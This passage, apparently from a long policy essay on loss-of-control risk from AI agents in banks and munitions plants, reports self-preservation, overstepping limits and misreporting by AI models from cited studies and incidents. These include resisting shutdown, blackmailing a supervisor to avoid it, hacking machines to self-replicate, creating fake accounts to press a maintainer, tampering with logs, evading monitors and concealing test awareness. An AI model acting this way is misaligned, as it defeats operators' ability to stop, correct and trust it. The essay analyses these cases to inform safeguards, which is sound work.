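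Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to shut down even if this interrupted its task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it to put shutdown above every other instruction.

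In a 2025 test, Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but not that they would do so when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He has four objections to using the maths experiment as evidence for that:

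- Nothing in the test could do significant harm.
- It was one study of one task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4.
- Further clarification removed the resistance altogether.

The last objection rests on work at Google DeepMind. When researchers there strengthened the instructions and told three leading models exactly how to comply, none resisted. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers said they would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing that, so confusion about conflicting instructions seems a better explanation of the original result.

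Thorstad's third objection is weaker than it looks, because Grok 4 was an outlier only after the researchers added instructions about shutdown. Without those instructions, the three most capable models all resisted shutdown nearly every time. An engineer trying to halt a payment agent in an emergency may not have written the ideal instruction beforehand. A bank also has much less to prove than Thorstad's opponents do. It needs to worry if its agent might ignore an order to stop during an ordinary task, and the experiment found something close to that. These models are no longer the latest, though, so their resistance rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

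There is also a theoretical argument that capable systems will tend to resist. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that is still running. Elliott Thornley has proved a version of this, which Thorstad sets out. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, in which case somebody presses it with probability g, or it can interfere and reduce the probability to f. In a simplified form, let U be the value the agent places on carrying on and P the value it places on being shut down. The gain from interfering is:

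(g − f) × (U − P)

This is positive whenever the agent prefers to carry on. For example, if g is 0.9, f is 0.1, U is 10 and P is 0, the agent gains 8 by interfering.

The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the results, not whether it has tampered with the button. If it assigned a penalty of more than 8 to tampering, it would leave the button alone. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when asked. An agent might also have several goals, including respect for what people want. The theorem does not settle the empirical question of whether developers can reliably train such preferences.

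### Experiments on self-copying

An agent that had copied itself elsewhere might survive even if its operator shut down the original. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether agents could break into other machines on a network and set up a working copy of a model there. They made the target machines vulnerable on purpose.

| Model in control of the agent | Attempts that succeeded |
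|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models. Air and colleagues found that a successful copy could attack another machine and produce further copies. If every copy made one attempt per round and a third of the attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double in about two and a half rounds, as long as suitable machines remained.

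These results make the premise more credible than it was a year earlier, but the top figure overstates what they show about a bank. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 copied a Qwen model, not themselves, so the copy that Opus left behind would have Qwen's lower success rate on the next machine. A bank's administrators also try to remove the kinds of weakness that the researchers put in, and few of its machines could run a large model. A copy of a payment agent on another company's server has no authority to send the bank's money unless it has also taken the credentials.

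### Spread to other organisations

The sixth premise concerns how a failure at one firm could become a national disaster. Pendleton and colleagues worry about concentration because a handful of companies supply both cloud services and the most advanced AI. Several large cloud failures have already shown what can happen when one of these companies has a problem. Pendleton and colleagues also note that electricity grids and communications networks are coming to rely on AI, which itself needs electricity and communications. A blackout could therefore disable the AI tools that a grid operator needs to restore power.

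Thapa and colleagues offer a framework for analysing how a failure might spread through shared models, data and suppliers, but they do not measure how often such cascades occur. Past failures in finance mostly stopped at one firm or lasted less than an hour. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step from a local failure to a wider one needs its own evidence. An agent can go wrong without the damage spreading, and someone may interrupt damage that does begin to spread.

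The good record in finance is only partly reassuring, because exchanges had no reason to design their trading halts for payment agents misbehaving at 50 banks on the same morning. Of the six premises, this one probably has the least direct evidence for or against it.

### Multiplying the premises

How likely the catastrophe seems depends heavily on how confident a person is in each of the six premises. If each premise has a probability of 0.5, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6 per cent. If each has a probability of 0.8, the result is about 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the probabilities, but they show that two people who disagree moderately about each premise can reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

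Leaving out the condition "given that the earlier ones hold" can make the estimate far too low. For example, if half of all operators are careful and half are careless, each step might have a probability of 0.1 at a careful operator and 0.9 at a careless one. The average for each step is then 0.5, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6 per cent. The true probability of all six is about 27 per cent, 17 times as high, because a careless operator is likely to fail at every step.

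The list of premises is also stricter than necessary. An agent does not need to withstand attempts to stop it if it finishes its damage before anyone notices, and it does not need to be fast if nobody can stop it. If at least one of the fourth and fifth premises has to hold, rather than both, and each premise has a probability of 0.5, the combined probability becomes 0.5^4 × 0.75, or 4.7 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly object to multiplying one set of factors for every route, because a person can misuse an AI system to do severe harm even if the system has little autonomy.

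Small risks also add up over many deployments. If each of n deployments has an independent probability p of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 deployments carries a risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is about 63 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, each deployment would need a risk of about one in 100,000. These figures are also illustrations.

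Failures are not independent when systems share a model or a supplier. In the extreme case, all 1,000 deployments use the same model, and only a fault in that model can cause a catastrophe. The chance of any catastrophe is then 0.1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if failures are independent, but all 1,000 systems fail at once. With 20 models, each used in 50 deployments, there is a 2 per cent chance that at least one group of 50 fails together. The average number of failures is one in all three cases. Because sharing increases the chance of a very large disaster even as it makes disasters rarer, a regulator who cares mainly about the stability of the whole system should prefer some variety, even if it means more small failures.

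### Apollo's state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues make a bolder claim about where all this leads. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself. After that, only a catalyst is missing. The catalyst could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, an error in a system whose goals are sound. They compare the situation to sitting on a powder keg. In outline, their argument runs:

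1. AI capabilities will keep growing, and competition will push operators to grant wider access.
2. Society will therefore probably reach a state of vulnerability, either through human decisions or because an AI system gains access that nobody meant it to have.
3. Nobody can guarantee that a system will never be misaligned or malfunction during its whole period of service.
4. Loss of control will therefore probably follow, and until somebody can give that guarantee, "every deployment is a roll of the dice".

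The first two steps are plausible. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" in its AI contracts is a good example of the pressure described in the scenarios. The scenarios also include a risk that debates about alignment often miss. Even if researchers solved the alignment problem completely, an ordinary software fault in a system with enough power could still be disastrous.

The move from the third step to the fourth is much weaker, because most malfunctions would not cause a loss of control even in a powerful system. Stix and colleagues cite GPT-2 and GPT-3, which gave bizarre answers about certain rare strings of text. When asked what one such string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute". A payment agent with that fault might garble a reference number, and many other faults would make it crash. A loss of control requires a fault that leaves the system working well enough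 to do sustained damage and also prevents people from stopping it. Stix and colleagues define the state of vulnerability as one in which a catalyst is sufficient for a loss of control, which builds several of the six premises into the definition.

A risk above zero also doesn't guarantee that the event will eventually happen. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year as engineers learn from smaller failures, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems become more dangerous. Stix and colleagues give reasons to fear that safeguards won't, since every new model or permission changes the risk, but they don't estimate the likelihood.

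They also allow for "suspended" loss of control, which has not happened yet but will later. A system that behaves well for 30 years could fit this description, so it is hard to see what would count as evidence against them. They later recommend keeping loss of control suspended permanently and suggest that this may be feasible, which would mean the disaster was never inevitable. They partly address this problem with the precautionary principle, arguing that people should assume the worse outcome because nobody can prove the better one. This is a rule for making decisions, not evidence about what will happen, though it may be sensible advice for a bank with a new agent.

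### Slow institutions and the difficulty of extinction

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out a sceptical position that takes AI seriously. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. They criticise both AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics for assuming that a superintelligent system would sweep such obstacles away.

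Their own tests also point to a technical limit, a growing gap between how well AI systems do on tasks where success is easy to check and on long, messy ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Evading a bank's staff for months would also be a long, messy task, so the result is some evidence against the fifth premise. It is less relevant to an agent that needs only a few minutes. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, and the results may change.

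If they are right about institutions, the first premise will become true more slowly than Stix and colleagues expect, and operators will have more time to learn. But slow change affects safeguards too. A bank that takes five years to adopt AI agents may take just as long to rewrite its emergency plans. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, and slow institutions could delay growth in either. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since a safe arrangement may have some margin to spare.

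Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences, with alignment as only one of them. They call resilience the most neglected and want to make it central. This is good advice for high-security sectors because resilience helps whether a failure comes from an attacker, a bug or a misaligned agent. If a country can keep paying wages while a large bank is offline, the sixth premise is less likely to hold.

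In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer explains that the RAND team he led asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario could be conclusively shown to threaten human extinction, and tried to disprove it.

| Route | Their finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive even if all 12,000 or so warheads exploded |
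| Engineered pandemics | A plausible extinction threat, but isolated communities would be very hard to reach |
| Climate change | Not enough with carbon dioxide, but possible with far more potent gases made on an industrial scale |

To succeed by any of these routes, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, although somebody might unintentionally build an AI system capable of all four.

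This is a serious problem for the claim that a plain malfunction could cause a strict loss of control such as human extinction, because a faulty payment agent will not meet four such difficult requirements by accident. But the analysis doesn't show that smaller disasters are unlikely, since the team deliberately left out global catastrophes and social collapse that some people would survive. A run of bank failures or a stockpile of defective missiles requires none of the four except, perhaps, control of a physical system.

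The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system in control would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years to carry out its plan. Past genocides also show that once someone has power over a population, killing it does not take advanced technology. Both points are true, but they assume that the system has already gained lasting power over all of humanity. The step that most needs explaining is how a system could get from a bank's treasury or an arms plant to that position.

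### Attempts to put numbers on the risk

Engineers in other industries estimate the likelihood of rare disasters by breaking them into steps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large example. It used fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to combinations of causes, and event trees, which start from an initial failure and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails.

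An event tree for a bank might begin with ten serious departures a year by its payment agent. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the payment limit misses one in ten of these, the monitor misses one in ten of those that get past the limit, and the order to stop fails in one in ten of the remaining cases. The bank should then expect one uncontrolled loss every hundred years. But if one departure in a hundred disables all three safeguards at once, it should expect one about every nine years.

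*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts this approach to AI and assigns a probability to each step to estimate, for example, the annual probability of a particular failure. Where data are missing, experts supply the estimates as ranges. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to show how uncertain the result is. For example, if each of the six premises has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, their product could be anywhere from 0.006 per cent to 26 per cent, a more than 4,000-fold difference.

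*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts estimating risks may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure or a much-discussed theoretical danger. For example, an expert asked about rogue agents after the summer of 2026 would probably think first of the Hugging Face incident. Some researchers have tried using language models in place of scarce experts. This is cheaper, but it is circular when the risks being estimated come from language models.

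*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, gives the fullest account of what such methods lack. Most current risk models assume that their quantities are independent, and modellers rarely justify this. But an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the next. Estimating every link quickly becomes impractical, since six premises have 15 pairs that might be linked and ten quantities have 45.

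Nobody can check the results against outcomes either, as they could check a flood model against past floods, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. For loss of control, there is also little history from which to draw up a full list of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues warn that many estimates may therefore be lower bounds, since they count only the scenarios that somebody thought to include.

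Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, try to lengthen the list of scenarios. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each one is. The idea comes from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack on a named street corner in Atlanta.

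In the simplest version of their model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z1 + Z2 + … + ZN(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the cost of one catastrophe. If a type of failure happened once in 50 years and cost $3 billion on average, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, but the actual loss would be zero in about 98 years out of 100. A bank that set aside $60 million a year could still become insolvent if the failure came early.

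Keeping the two teams apart is a good idea, because vivid detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters can spot implausible steps. But the method misses whatever the writers fail to imagine, and its simple version treats losses as independent, which would be untrue if firms shared AI suppliers.

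Estimates are also comparable only if they measure the same outcome. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, and doubts that such figures help policymakers. California's Senate Bill 53 uses a far lower threshold for catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The probability of an event on that scale could be high even if the probability of extinction were practically zero.

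Rough models can still help an operator choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions and checking whether they rank the options in the same order, even if their totals differ. The six premises allow a simple version of this check. If a safeguard halves the probability of one premise without changing the others, it halves the product, whatever the other probabilities are. A bank can therefore look for the premise whose probability is cheapest to reduce without knowing its total risk.

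## Limiting what a deployed system can do

An operator can usually start reducing its risk by limiting an AI agent's access, because it chooses what to connect the agent to and can do so without understanding the model. Stix and colleagues base their main practical advice on this. They concede that a framework based on a model's abilities would be more natural, but researchers do not agree on which abilities a model would need to escape control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. For example, they disagree on whether the model would have to copy itself. A bank does not need to settle these questions to decide whether its agent may pay a new recipient.

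### Apollo's framework

The operator first decides whether the deployment is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe harm and spread quickly. To decide this, the operator traces which other systems, with or without AI, depend on the agent, and has a team try to set off a cascade of failures. If the remaining risks outweigh the benefits, the operator should not deploy the agent.

Next, the operator lists the affordances the agent would have and removes any that the task does not need. The operator then works out every action that each remaining affordance makes possible, including harmful ones. An affordance can also change the answer to the first question. For example, an agent that only drafts a schedule may be harmless until somebody connects it to the machines.

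Finally, the operator limits the system's permissions to those it needs for its task. This is the rule of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 for ordinary programs and users. It limits the damage from an accident or an attack as well as from a misaligned model. Stix and colleagues warn that an agent with permission to run arbitrary code can act without its overseer knowing. They also want operators to consider whether an agent should be able to ask staff for more access.

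One example is an assistant that manages one person's email. It loses internet access, which it does not need to answer messages. It can archive emails but not delete them, and it can see on the calendar when the user is busy but not why. With these limits, the assistant is nearly as useful as before. The user should repeat the review at intervals, and also after switching to a more capable model or starting to use the inbox for more confidential matters.

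### A scheduling agent in a munitions plant

The choices are harder in a munitions plant. In an invented example, a fuse factory wants an AI agent to plan each week's production and order parts so that the line never stands idle. The supplier proposes to connect the agent to everything that might be useful.

The proposed connection to the machine controllers makes this scheduling deployment high-stakes, because a wrong setting could put faulty fuses in several armies' stockpiles. A failure could also spread through purchasing. If the company's other plants order from the same parts list, one wrong specification would reach all of them.

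| Proposed access | Decision | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders, stock levels and machine availability | Keep, without permission to edit | Almost nothing |
| Write the production schedule | Keep, except for the shift in progress | A supervisor has to replan after a breakdown |
| Change machine settings | Remove | A technician enters the settings at each changeover |
| Write inspection records | Remove | Inspectors enter their own results |
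| Order parts | Keep, for approved parts and suppliers, up to $50,000 an order and $200,000 a week | A buyer handles larger orders |
| Add suppliers or change specifications | Remove | Delays when an approved supplier runs out |
| Browse the internet | Remove, and supply a daily price file | Prices can be a day old |
| Create accounts and change passwords | Remove | Nothing, for this task |

If the line has eight changeovers a day and each takes a technician 15 minutes, that is 14 hours of work a week. If buyers spend another five hours a week on large orders, the restrictions add 19 hours of work a week, which costs about $79,000 a year at $80 an hour. Slower purchasing and replanning would add to that cost.

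The agent can no longer spoil a fuse by changing a setting and then record the fuse as sound. It can still schedule production so tightly that nobody has time to maintain the machines, or waste up to $200,000 a week on parts that the plant does not need. Managers should notice either problem, though perhaps not quickly. The plant also has to give the agent its own account, because an agent that logs in as a buyer has all of the buyer's permissions, including any that its instructions forbid it to use.

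### Isolation, hard limits and separate authorisation

Thapa and colleagues call this general approach "bounded deployment". Besides narrow permissions, it includes isolation, human approval and a way to undo what the system has done.

Physical isolation is rarely complete, because an agent needs information to do its job. The factory's agent, for example, has to receive prices and send orders. A one-way hardware link can stop the price file's sender from seeing anything inside the plant, but an attacker could still hide instructions in the file. People also carry data across the gap. In 2008, an infected flash drive plugged into a US military laptop in the Middle East let a spying program into the Pentagon's classified networks, and the clean-up took about 14 months.

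Operators also give up isolation because connections are useful. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AISI deliberately enabled internet access in its July 2026 hacking tests, which was then its standard practice. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI no longer enables access by default and now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026). A munitions plant should meet at least the same standard.

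A device or program outside the AI system enforces hard limits, so they hold no matter what the system decides. Trading limits are the main example in finance. In a fuse factory, the machine controllers could reject any setting outside the range that engineers have approved.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is the best-known example of why hard limits matter. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware that blocked dangerous doses. The makers of the Therac-25 relied much more on software, and between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who studied the accidents, found that the Therac-20's software contained one of the same faults, but it had only blown fuses because the hardware prevented an overdose.

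A hard limit does not stop a setting that is within the approved range but wrong for a particular batch. An attacker may also target the limit itself. In 2017 attackers got into a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which were there only to shut the plant down in an emergency. Staff had left a physical key switch in the position that allowed reprogramming. The attackers revealed themselves by accidentally triggering a shutdown.

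Actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a batch of fuses to an army, need separate authorisation from a person, using a credential that the agent does not hold. It is not always obvious which actions are irreversible. Sealing a fuse is a routine step, but afterwards inspectors may be unable to examine the inside without destroying it. A second credential also adds little protection if one intruder can get both. The thieves who broke into Bangladesh Bank's systems in 2016 had credentials to create payment messages and to approve them. They requested nearly $1 billion and stole $81 million.

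### Human approval

People review decisions well when they have few to check and enough time for each. As an operator gives an agent more work, reviewers tend to have too many decisions and too little time.

Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, too many for anyone to investigate. Approval requests for an AI agent could also arrive faster than people can review them, and each pending request delays the work.

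Over-trust is harder to notice than overload. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with a simple flight simulation in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Volunteers who had a computer aid missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to point out, while volunteers without the aid missed only 3 per cent of the same events. The problem probably gets worse as agents improve, because a supervisor who has approved a thousand sound schedules has little reason to read the next one closely. A plant could measure this by occasionally inserting a schedule with a known fault, much as airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans.

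An agent might also pressure the person who must approve its work. In the worst of the AISI incidents, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. In the fuse factory, a buyer who receives an urgent request from "the production manager" should confirm it by telephone or another channel the agent cannot use.

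### Monitoring

Monitoring means checking an agent's actions, outputs and written reasoning for signs of trouble while it works. The monitor is now commonly a second AI model, because people could not review everything an agent does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services and critical infrastructure among the high-stakes settings for agents.

False alarms limit what a monitor can achieve. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and makes one dangerous mistake every 100 days. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions will raise 100 false alarms a day, or about 10,000 for each dangerous mistake. The people who check the alerts will soon expect all of them to be false. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but makes the monitor more likely to miss the real mistake.

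Recent models are also harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report for AISI, found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) gives the report's main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning therefore has less evidence to work with.

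AISI also asked models to break out of simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs in that enclosure. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

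That last result is encouraging for a plant that restricts its agents, because if an agent has to take many unusual steps before it can do harm, a monitor has many chances to notice. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But an operator should store the agent's logs where the agent cannot edit them. OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to tamper with their own records, according to 凤凰网科技.

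Searching the records afterwards can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, missed the fourth incident because it left out a set in which the model also had internet access. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that companies cannot contain what they cannot see. This is a good reason not to rely on isolation alone, but the claim is too broad, because a machine controller that rejects a dangerous setting works even if nobody is watching.

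### Why a good test result proves less than it did

Operators normally want evidence that an agent behaves well before they give it any authority. This evidence has become weaker because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In a pre-deployment test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Models do not always mention such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

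Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system able to deceive people could behave well only in tests. However, the 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 did this, because a model can consider whether it is being tested, decide that it cannot tell, and behave as it would have anyway.

Over the same period, Anthropic's models became much less likely to reach outside a sandbox in tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

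Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's and AISI's studies of the July incident, which could be due to better training, greater awareness of tests, or both. The two organisations disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of tests changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic's audit found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5.

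Mythos 5.2 broke out of bounds in 3.1 per cent of scenarios overall, but its rate may be higher when it does not suspect a test. Suppose that it broke out only when it did not suspect one. If it suspected a test in 43 per cent of scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 5.4 per cent, still a huge improvement on Mythos 5. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent, its rate in the rest would be about 78 per cent. Neither result is an estimate of the true rate, because the figures come from different tests and the assumption is extreme. The first seems closer to the truth, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, but nobody has measured this.

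Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July incident in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour because a model thought it was in a simulation.

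A plant can supplement laboratory tests by testing the scheduling agent on real work. For several months, the agent could draft schedules from live orders while a person continues to write the schedule the plant actually uses, and the plant could then compare the two. The agent would receive the same information as in normal use, so it would have fewer clues that it was being tested. This would not catch an agent that waited for wider permissions before misbehaving, or one that misbehaved only in rare conditions.

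### Official guidance and binding rules

The most relevant official advice for factories and utilities is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia, published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to:

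- ask whether they need AI for the task or whether an established tool would do;
- send data out of the control network to the AI system, and avoid giving that system a permanent way in;
- keep people responsible for safety decisions, and not leave those decisions to language models;
- require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products;
- plan for the AI system to fail without disrupting essential operations.

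This advice is sound and close to what Stix and colleagues recommend, but none of it is binding. Thapa and colleagues also find that existing frameworks give infrastructure operators limited help with practical constraints such as old equipment.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Makers of these systems must design them so that people can override or stop them and stay aware of the risk of trusting them too much. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's credit, but not sending a bank's payments.

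Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to apply least privilege, allowing only the access to their systems that approved activities require. The act makes no exception for AI agents, so a bank that gave its payment agent permissions it didn't need could be breaking the law.

American arms makers that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have a similar duty to follow least privilege under the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. At the middle of the three certification levels, they must also list their industrial equipment, but assessors do not check it against most of the requirements, which leaves an important gap. The rules are mainly meant to keep secrets from leaking, so they would protect the design of a fuse better than they would stop an AI agent from spoiling the fuses being made.

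### Whether strict limits defeat the purpose

Operators buy AI agents to save time and labour, and strict limits reduce those savings. This objection to limits is strongest for payments. If a bank makes 2,000 payments a day and a clerk needs two minutes to approve each one, approval takes about 67 hours of work a day, which leaves little reason to use an agent. If the agent needs approval only for the most unusual 2 per cent, the work falls to 80 minutes. The bank keeps most of the benefit, but the check catches harmful payments only if they look unusual.

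Planning work loses much less of its benefit when a person has to check the output. If an engineer spent an eight-hour day checking the plan that software produced in the US Navy's shipbuilding trial, the Navy would still save about 95 per cent of the 160 hours the job used to take. Most of the value lay in producing the plan, which software can do without permission to carry it out.

The fuse factory's restrictions cost about $79,000 a year. If a hidden fault in its fuses would cost $500 million, the restrictions are worth the money if they reduce the yearly chance of such a fault by more than about one in 6,300. But most of that loss would fall on the armies that bought the fuses. If the factory would lose only $20 million, the restrictions would be worth the money to the factory only if they reduced the chance by at least one in 250. A well-run factory could therefore choose weaker limits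 than its customers would want, which is a good argument for writing the limits into contracts or law.

This reply is weaker in wartime, when a shortage of fuses can also cost lives. A plant might reasonably let its agent replan the current shift during an emergency. Temporary permissions can become permanent, so each should have an expiry date that the agent cannot change.

Stix and colleagues do not expect such restrictions to be enough forever, both because there is pressure to loosen them and because they think much more advanced systems may find ways around them that nobody can currently foresee.

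## Stopping the system, recovering and reporting

If an agent gets past its limits, the operator has to stop it, repair the damage and warn anyone else at risk. The German broadcaster DW explains that the "kill switches" used to stop AI systems come in different types and levels, depending on what has gone wrong. The imaginary bank would have to take four steps to stop its payment agent completely.

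| Step | What the bank does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cut access | Cancels the agent's credentials and blocks its payments at the gateway | The agent has a second account, or a session stays open |
| Halt the model | Shuts down the agent's software, or has the supplier stop answering its requests | A program that the agent wrote earlier keeps running |
| Cancel actions under way | Removes payments from the queue and recalls instructions to other firms | Payments that have already arrived are final |
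| Run the service without the agent | Gives urgent payments to clerks or to simpler software | Too few people have the authority or the practice |

Staff should usually cut the agent's access first, because a block at the gateway works whatever the model is doing. They also need to copy the agent's records before they wipe or restart anything, or they may never find the cause. But they should not delay the block to make that copy if it takes 20 minutes.

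### Why an operator may not dare to use the switch

A sudden stop can leave transactions half finished. On the afternoon of 26 June 1974, German regulators closed a failing bank, Bankhaus Herstatt. Other banks had already paid it Deutsche marks that day but never received the dollars they were due in New York. A bank that halts its AI agent halfway through a currency exchange could leave its trading partners unpaid in the same way, on a smaller scale.

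Stopping a system can also do more harm than the original problem. In May 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution, and many filling stations ran dry.

The decision depends on three quantities. If p is the probability that the agent is really out of control, D the damage that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping, the bank should stop the agent when:

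p × D > C

Suppose a runaway agent would cost the bank $300 million. If clerks can take over the urgent payments, stopping the agent costs $10 million, and the officer on duty should stop it once the chance of that loss exceeds about 3 per cent. If nobody can take over, stopping the agent means missing the evening payments, which costs $100 million, and the officer should wait until the chance exceeds about 33 per cent. A bank with no fallback will therefore tend to use its switch too late, even if the switch works perfectly and the officer has the same evidence.

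Shutting off a model at the supplier may cut off more users than necessary. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. A bank that relied on one of those models would have lost its agent even though the agent had not malfunctioned.

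Sometimes only the operator can stop an AI system. Anthropic cannot shut down the models it has delivered to the Pentagon, and no developer can recall a model that a bank has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

### Plans for an emergency

The RAND study by Somani and colleagues divides preparation into detection, escalation and containment. For detection, it recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it, and that governments share information, including on who has large amounts of computing power. For escalation, it recommends that developers write clear procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments protect whistleblowers at AI companies and consider making incident reports mandatory. It also calls for rapid, flexible containment measures.

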